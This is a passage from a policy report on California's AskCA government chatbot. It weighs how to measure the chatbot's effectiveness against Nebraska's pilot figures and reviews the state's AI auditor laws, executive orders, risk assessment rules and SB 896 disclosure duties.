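A correct answer is of little use to someone who then gives up on a confusing application form. ODI could count how many people click AskCA's links, but a click shows only that a page opened. In Nebraska's pilot, for example, the assistant produced more than 3,400 referrals to online services while answering over 88,000 questions from more than 38,000 users, according to StateScoop's *After successful DMV pilot, Nebraska expands Tyler Technologies AI tools statewide*. That is about one referral for every 26 questions, which isn't necessarily bad, since somebody who asks about opening hours doesn't need a referral. But the article doesn't include how many referrals led to a renewed license or a completed form.

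The best-known result from Nebraska is a 20% fall in calls, which officials and the vendor have described differently. Flautt (2026), a director at the vendor, Tyler Technologies, put the drop at roughly 20% for driver and licensing services in the months after the launch in *AI at Enterprise Scale*. The deputy director of the motor vehicle department told StateScoop that the drop applied "in some areas". The Office of the Governor of Nebraska later reported a 20% reduction in call volume, with no qualification, in *Gov. Pillen Announces and Encourages Use of AI Chatbot on State Website*.

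The sources also give conflicting dates. StateScoop placed the three-month pilot between May and August, but Flautt had published several of the same results in March 2026, and Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska DMV introduces virtual assistant to assist online users* (2026) reported in January that the assistant was already available. The governor's start date of December 2025 is therefore almost certainly right. The 88,000 questions probably cover the first three months, since Flautt reported nearly 1,000 a day for that period. The governor's figure of more than 188,000 probably covers a longer period.

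The dates matter because none of these accounts mentions a comparison group. Calls to a motor vehicle office can rise and fall with the season, renewal deadlines and changes to its website, so comparing calls before and after a December launch can't separate these effects from the assistant's. Nebraska could have compared call numbers with those from the same months in earlier years, or introduced the assistant for some services first and checked whether calls about the others fell too.

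Even a real fall in calls can be a bad sign, because people stop calling not only when they have what they need but also when a chatbot has wrongly told them they don't qualify. More calls might be a sign that AskCA is succeeding, if disaster survivors phoned to apply for programs they hadn't known about before using it.

Nebraska has published a success rate for its new statewide assistant, Nebraska Navigator, but California has not published one for AskCA. State employees tested Navigator on more than 5,000 questions before it went live on 1 September, and the Office of the Governor of Nebraska reported a 95% success rate. With that many questions, the margin of error from sampling is only about half a percentage point. But the announcement doesn't define success, so the figure could mean that 95% of answers were correct or only that 95% were relevant.

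Time saved is also hard to measure. Flautt reported that visitors spent 10% less time navigating Nebraska's motor vehicle website, which could mean they found answers sooner or left sooner. British testers said GOV.UK Chat saved them time, and some said it spared them a phone call. For AskCA, the measured time should include opening the links and confirming the answer with the agency, as ODI tells people to do, because a ten-second reply that takes half an hour to check may be no faster than calling 211.

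A randomized trial like the one in Colorado would deal with most of these problems. ODI could give 400 volunteers the same invented case, such as a renter who has lost her home, and ask them to find the right program, office and deadline. Half would use AskCA, and half would use search engines and state websites as they do now. If 60% of the second group succeeded, a trial of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 73% with AskCA. ODI could also measure how long each group took and how many people were confident in a wrong answer. To learn whether real users reached services, ODI would still have to follow up with consenting testers some weeks later.

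## The auditor laws and the rules that apply to AskCA

No California law requires ODI to run a trial like that or to let an outside auditor examine AskCA. SB 813 and AB 1405, which Newsom signed on the day he introduced the assistant, mainly regulate AI auditors. ODI's duties come from older rules on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content. These rules include the 2024 law SB 896, two executive orders and the state's internal policies.

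### SB 813 and independent verification organizations

SB 813 directs GovOps to set up a system for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs). An IVO is an AI auditor that GovOps has recognized as having proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems or models and in choosing how to measure them, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Companies, universities and nonprofits can all qualify. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney says the framework is voluntary and the law takes effect on 1 January.

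GovOps must publish its application requirements and criteria by 1 January 2028, along with procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the Legislature. The law sets no deadline for designating the first IVO.

A company may pay an IVO market rates to assess it, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Financial auditors are paid in much the same way, and a familiar weakness is that a client who dislikes one auditor's findings can hire another next time. IVOs must report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to report what they found in the systems they assessed.

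The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page on SB 813 is out of date, so the statute is a more reliable source. The summary still describes an AI standards and safety commission, which was in an earlier version that the California State Assembly analyzed but is not in the final law.

The final wording also leaves unclear whether an organization that assesses only risks can become an IVO. An IVO has to be an "AI auditor", which SB 813 defines as someone who conducts audits connected with compliance with state law. But under another provision, an IVO doesn't have to conduct compliance audits. The earlier version avoided this problem by also counting assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as audits. GovOps will probably have to settle the question.

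### AB 1405 and the auditor registry

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 prohibits anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with GovOps, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered AI audit examines the controls, processes or systems an organization needs for its AI to comply with state law. SB 813 uses the same definition.

GovOps must open the registry by the same date, publish each auditor's services, certifications and procedures, and let people report misconduct. It may remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

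Registered auditors may not take on an audit if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They may not audit their own work, and the people conducting an audit may not seek a job with the client during the audit. The audit report must include the results, the evidence for them, and anything within the audit's scope that the auditor couldn't examine.

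The auditor gives this report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it. Residents will be able to look up who audits AI systems and what methods they use, but not what the auditors found.

The final law covers voluntary audits as well as those required by state statute. In 2025, the bill covered only the required ones, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Lawmakers weakened the ban on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version would have barred this for 12 months after an audit, but the final law bars it only until the audit ends. Lawmakers also delayed the start date from 2027 to 2029.

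GovOps estimated that the 2025 version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The final law lets GovOps charge auditors annual fees up to the reasonable cost of running the program.

*AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan) Artificial intelligence* (2026), a letter from the philanthropic organization Omidyar Network, called the two bills "complementary". That description is fair because SB 813 could help a buyer find an auditor with proven expertise, while AB 1405 sets minimum standards for anyone who sells a covered audit.

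### Whether AskCA needs an audit

Neither law requires an audit of AskCA. AB 1405 places its duties on auditors, and SB 813 expressly doesn't make an audit a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI in California. The laws' effect would depend on who commissions an assessment and what it examines.

Suppose ODI hires a firm to grade 1,000 of AskCA's answers and to check that every chat displays an AI notice. Checking the notice would be a covered audit, because state law requires the notice. Grading the answers probably wouldn't be, because neither the auditor laws nor SB 896 sets a minimum accuracy for a state chatbot. In December 2026, any firm could do both jobs. From 2029, AB 1405 would require the firm to register before offering to check the notice, but probably not before grading answers, the test that matters most to residents.

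If Anthropic paid an IVO to assess Claude, the IVO might test whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It might also check whether Anthropic follows the safety framework that another California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish. The second check would be a covered audit. ODI would have no part in either, and Anthropic could keep the results private unless another law required their release.

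Even a very favorable assessment of Claude wouldn't show that AskCA's answers are right. If AskCA's search gives Claude an outdated county page, the Altadena renter will get the wrong deadline even if Claude passed every safety test. Liu and colleagues' study of public-service questions suggests that this kind of failure is common. A test of how often Claude makes things up would be more relevant, but only if it used the same version of Claude as AskCA. Judging AskCA requires testing the whole system, including its search, sources and instructions.

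Neither law prevents ODI from continuing to run AskCA, or opening it to the general public, without an assessment. In 2029, California could have a long list of qualified auditors and still not have had any of them examine AskCA.

### Whether AskCA's evaluators count as auditors

U.S. Digital Response and Stanford's RegLab, which help measure AskCA's performance, probably meet AB 1405's definition of an AI auditor. The definition includes any person, partnership or corporation that evaluates AI for someone else. Unlike SB 813, AB 1405 doesn't mention universities or nonprofits, but California's Government Code normally counts organizations as persons.

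The label has few consequences by itself. Auditors must register only to perform covered audits, and measuring how well AskCA answers questions probably isn't one, so the two organizations could continue this work after 2029 without registering. AB 1405's independence standards apply only to registered auditors.

The standards would matter if ODI asked either organization to audit AskCA's legal compliance. The two already help improve AskCA, according to the Office of Governor Newsom. Suggesting improvements wouldn't disqualify them, because auditors are expected to recommend fixes under AB 1405, but building part of the tool could. For example, if RegLab designed the filter that removes names from chats, it couldn't audit that filter. It also couldn't audit its own evaluation framework if ODI adopted the framework as one of AskCA's controls.

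Both organizations also advise the state through a working group that GovOps leads. Judging whether this would reasonably be expected to impair their independence requires more information about their roles than the state has published. AskCA's information page uses the term "independent partners", which isn't a legal status. No partner can be an IVO yet, because SB 813 isn't in force.

### GovOps on both sides

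GovOps oversees ODI and leads generative AI work across the administration, according to the California Government Operations Agency's *Generative AI (GenAI) Executive Order* page. Under the new laws, GovOps will also decide which auditors become IVOs and which to remove from the registry. An auditor who found that ODI had broken the law would therefore be criticizing part of the agency that regulates auditors.

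Both laws deal with an auditor's independence from its client, but neither deals with a client that is part of GovOps. SB 813 directs GovOps to consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses or that party's affiliates. An IVO also needs GovOps's approval to stay in business, but the phrase probably doesn't cover that kind of dependence. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have raised this issue publicly, and GovOps doesn't appear to have addressed it.

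The laws do limit how GovOps could use its power. GovOps must publish its criteria for IVOs. Before removing an auditor from the registry, it must explain why in writing and give the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. ODI could also hire a licensed accounting firm. If GovOps decided the firm had violated AB 1405, it would have to notify the California Board of Accountancy, which is in a different department and would do its own investigation.

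The problem is hypothetical for now, since nobody has to audit AskCA and neither system exists yet. When GovOps writes its procedures, it could largely prevent the problem by promising to let an outside body decide any dispute over an audit of its own offices.

### The executive orders

The governor ordered the state to build a tool very similar to AskCA. The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on 30 March, gave GovOps, ODI and three other departments 120 days to develop a generative AI pilot that organized services by life event, such as disaster relief, starting a business or finding a job. The deadline was 28 July, six weeks before Newsom introduced AskCA. ODI may still have met it, because the order only required the departments to develop a pilot by then, not to announce it.

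The order also asked for recommendations on new certifications, in which companies selling to the state would explain their safeguards against harmful bias and civil rights violations. The recommendations were due the same day, a month after the Anthropic agreement. The law firm Akin Gump points out in *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) that the order doesn't direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. New certifications therefore might not apply to the agreement under which Anthropic helps with AskCA.

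An earlier order, N-12-23, requires generative AI pilots to measure how the technology can improve residents' experience with government services and their access to them (State of California, *Executive order*, 2023). The state has published no such measurement for AskCA.

The 2023 order also required GovOps, the Department of Technology and ODI to write guidelines for analyzing how a new AI tool may affect vulnerable communities. Agencies must use them when deciding whether and how to deploy a tool. According to the March 2026 order, the state has published the guidelines. Because ODI shared responsibility for writing them, it should know better than most agencies how to apply them, but it hasn't published an analysis of AskCA. A useful analysis would cover people who read neither English nor Spanish, and people in counties where 211 can't serve as a backup.

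ODI has to follow both orders because it answers to the governor. But neither gives residents rights they can enforce in court, so nobody could sue ODI under them for skipping the analysis.

### The risk assessment

State agencies must complete a risk assessment for every generative AI system they buy or build. The form, the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), rates a system as low, moderate or high risk, and the highest rating in any category becomes the overall rating. Public-facing systems appear to start at moderate, and processing information that identifies people raises the rating to high. AskCA asks users to omit this information, but some will type it anyway, so either rating is plausible. Skills Matching processes entire résumés and would very probably be rated high.

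If the rating is moderate or high, the agency must consult the Department of Technology and confirm that the system meets a list of mandatory safeguards. One safeguard requires the agency to opt out of any feature that would let its data train commercial AI systems, which could include Anthropic's. This strengthens ODI's promise not to train the model on chats. The agency must also keep data in the United States and cite credible sources for facts it publishes. ODI's public statements about data storage and links are consistent with both requirements.

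The human verification requirement is harder for a live chatbot to meet. The form requires the workflow to include a human check "to ensure accuracy and factuality of the output". If that means a person must approve every answer before the user sees it, AskCA almost certainly doesn't comply, and neither would any other chatbot that replies in seconds. The Department of Technology presumably accepts something looser, such as experts checking the source material and staff reviewing conversations afterward. The form also has a box for marking safeguards as not applicable.

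ODI's completed form should include the version of the model, the method for catching made-up answers and the way for users to get an error corrected. Outsiders can't determine these details themselves, and completed forms are confidential. The good reasons for keeping security details secret don't seem to apply to the correction process, so ODI could publish that part separately.

The State Administrative Manual, California's rulebook for its own agencies, adds other duties. As it stood in February 2025, its section *Artificial Intelligence Introduction-4986* required agencies to assess privacy risks, test a pilot system's accuracy, and let people opt out of the AI and speak to a person. Agencies that developed a generative AI system for public use also had to post a summary of its training data. ODI might argue that the training-data rule doesn't apply because it built AskCA on a model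 Anthropic had already trained.

The state also keeps an inventory of high-risk automated decision systems, which Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) defines as systems that assist or replace officials' decisions about matters such as housing, education or health care. AskCA probably isn't one, because it points people to programs and leaves the decisions to the agencies that run them. But the manual requires a separate inventory of high-risk uses of generative AI, based on the risk assessment. AskCA would belong in this second inventory if ODI rated its risk high.

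### SB 896 and the right to know

SB 896 is a statute, so it carries more legal weight than the orders and the manual. It turned parts of the 2023 order into law, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Senate Bill 896 (Dodd, Bill), Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024). The act applies when a state agency uses generative AI to communicate directly with a person about government services and benefits, which is what AskCA does.

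The agency must tell the person that AI generated the communication. In a chatbot, this notice must be "prominently displayed throughout the interaction", according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 896* (2024). A notice that users dismiss before their first question wouldn't be enough. Audio messages need a spoken notice at the start and end. AskCA accepts spoken questions, but ODI hasn't said that it answers aloud.

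The agency must also explain how to contact one of its human employees, or link to a page that does. For AskCA, this means someone at ODI. That would help a user who wants to report a mistake, but it would help the Altadena renter less, because an ODI employee may not know whether the county still accepts late applications. A 211 specialist might be more useful to her, but giving her the 211 number wouldn't satisfy the law.

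Skills Matching may fall outside SB 896, because a state job isn't obviously a government service or benefit. A 2026 bill by Assembly Member Tri Ta would have removed this doubt by requiring the notice whenever an agency used generative AI to communicate directly with the public. It passed the Assembly 73 to 0, according to CalMatters' *AB 2412* (2026), but its final Senate committee hearing was canceled in June at Ta's request.

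### Checking AskCA against the rules

AskCA's public pages provide some evidence of compliance, but much of what the rules require happens inside the chat or in confidential files.

| Duty | What the public pages show | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Display an AI notice throughout the chat | "California government AI assistant" as a heading on several pages | Whether a notice stays visible during a conversation |
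| Explain how to contact an ODI employee | An email address in the conditions of use | Whether the chat includes the address or a link to it |
| Let people opt out and speak to a person | No phone line or transfer to a person | Whether the chat offers either |
| Assess risk and privacy | A statement that ODI follows statewide requirements for approved AI tools | The assessments, the risk rating and the safeguards |
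| Post a summary of training data | No summary | Whether ODI thinks the duty applies |
| Consider vulnerable communities | A statement that ODI tests for bias and accessibility | The analysis and the test results |

SB 896 lets the agency choose the method of contact, so AskCA's lack of a phone line doesn't violate it. In its conditions of use, the California Office of Data and Innovation invites general questions and error reports by email, and an employee presumably reads them. But the law requires the communication itself to include the contact information, so an address on a separate page would count only if the chat linked to it.

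The manual's opt-out is more demanding because it calls for a way to speak to a real person. An email address is a weak substitute when someone has just lost a home and needs an answer that day. ODI's page for people who fail the identity check has a "Get more help" option, but the wording leaves unclear whether it leads to a person.

Testers can check both SB 896 duties in about a minute. They can scroll through a long conversation to see whether the AI notice stays on the screen, then see whether the chat provides a way to contact an ODI employee. If either is missing, they can email ODI and cite section 11549.66 of the Government Code. SB 896 sets no penalty for an agency that ignores it, so a tester who gets no reply might do better to write to their state legislator.
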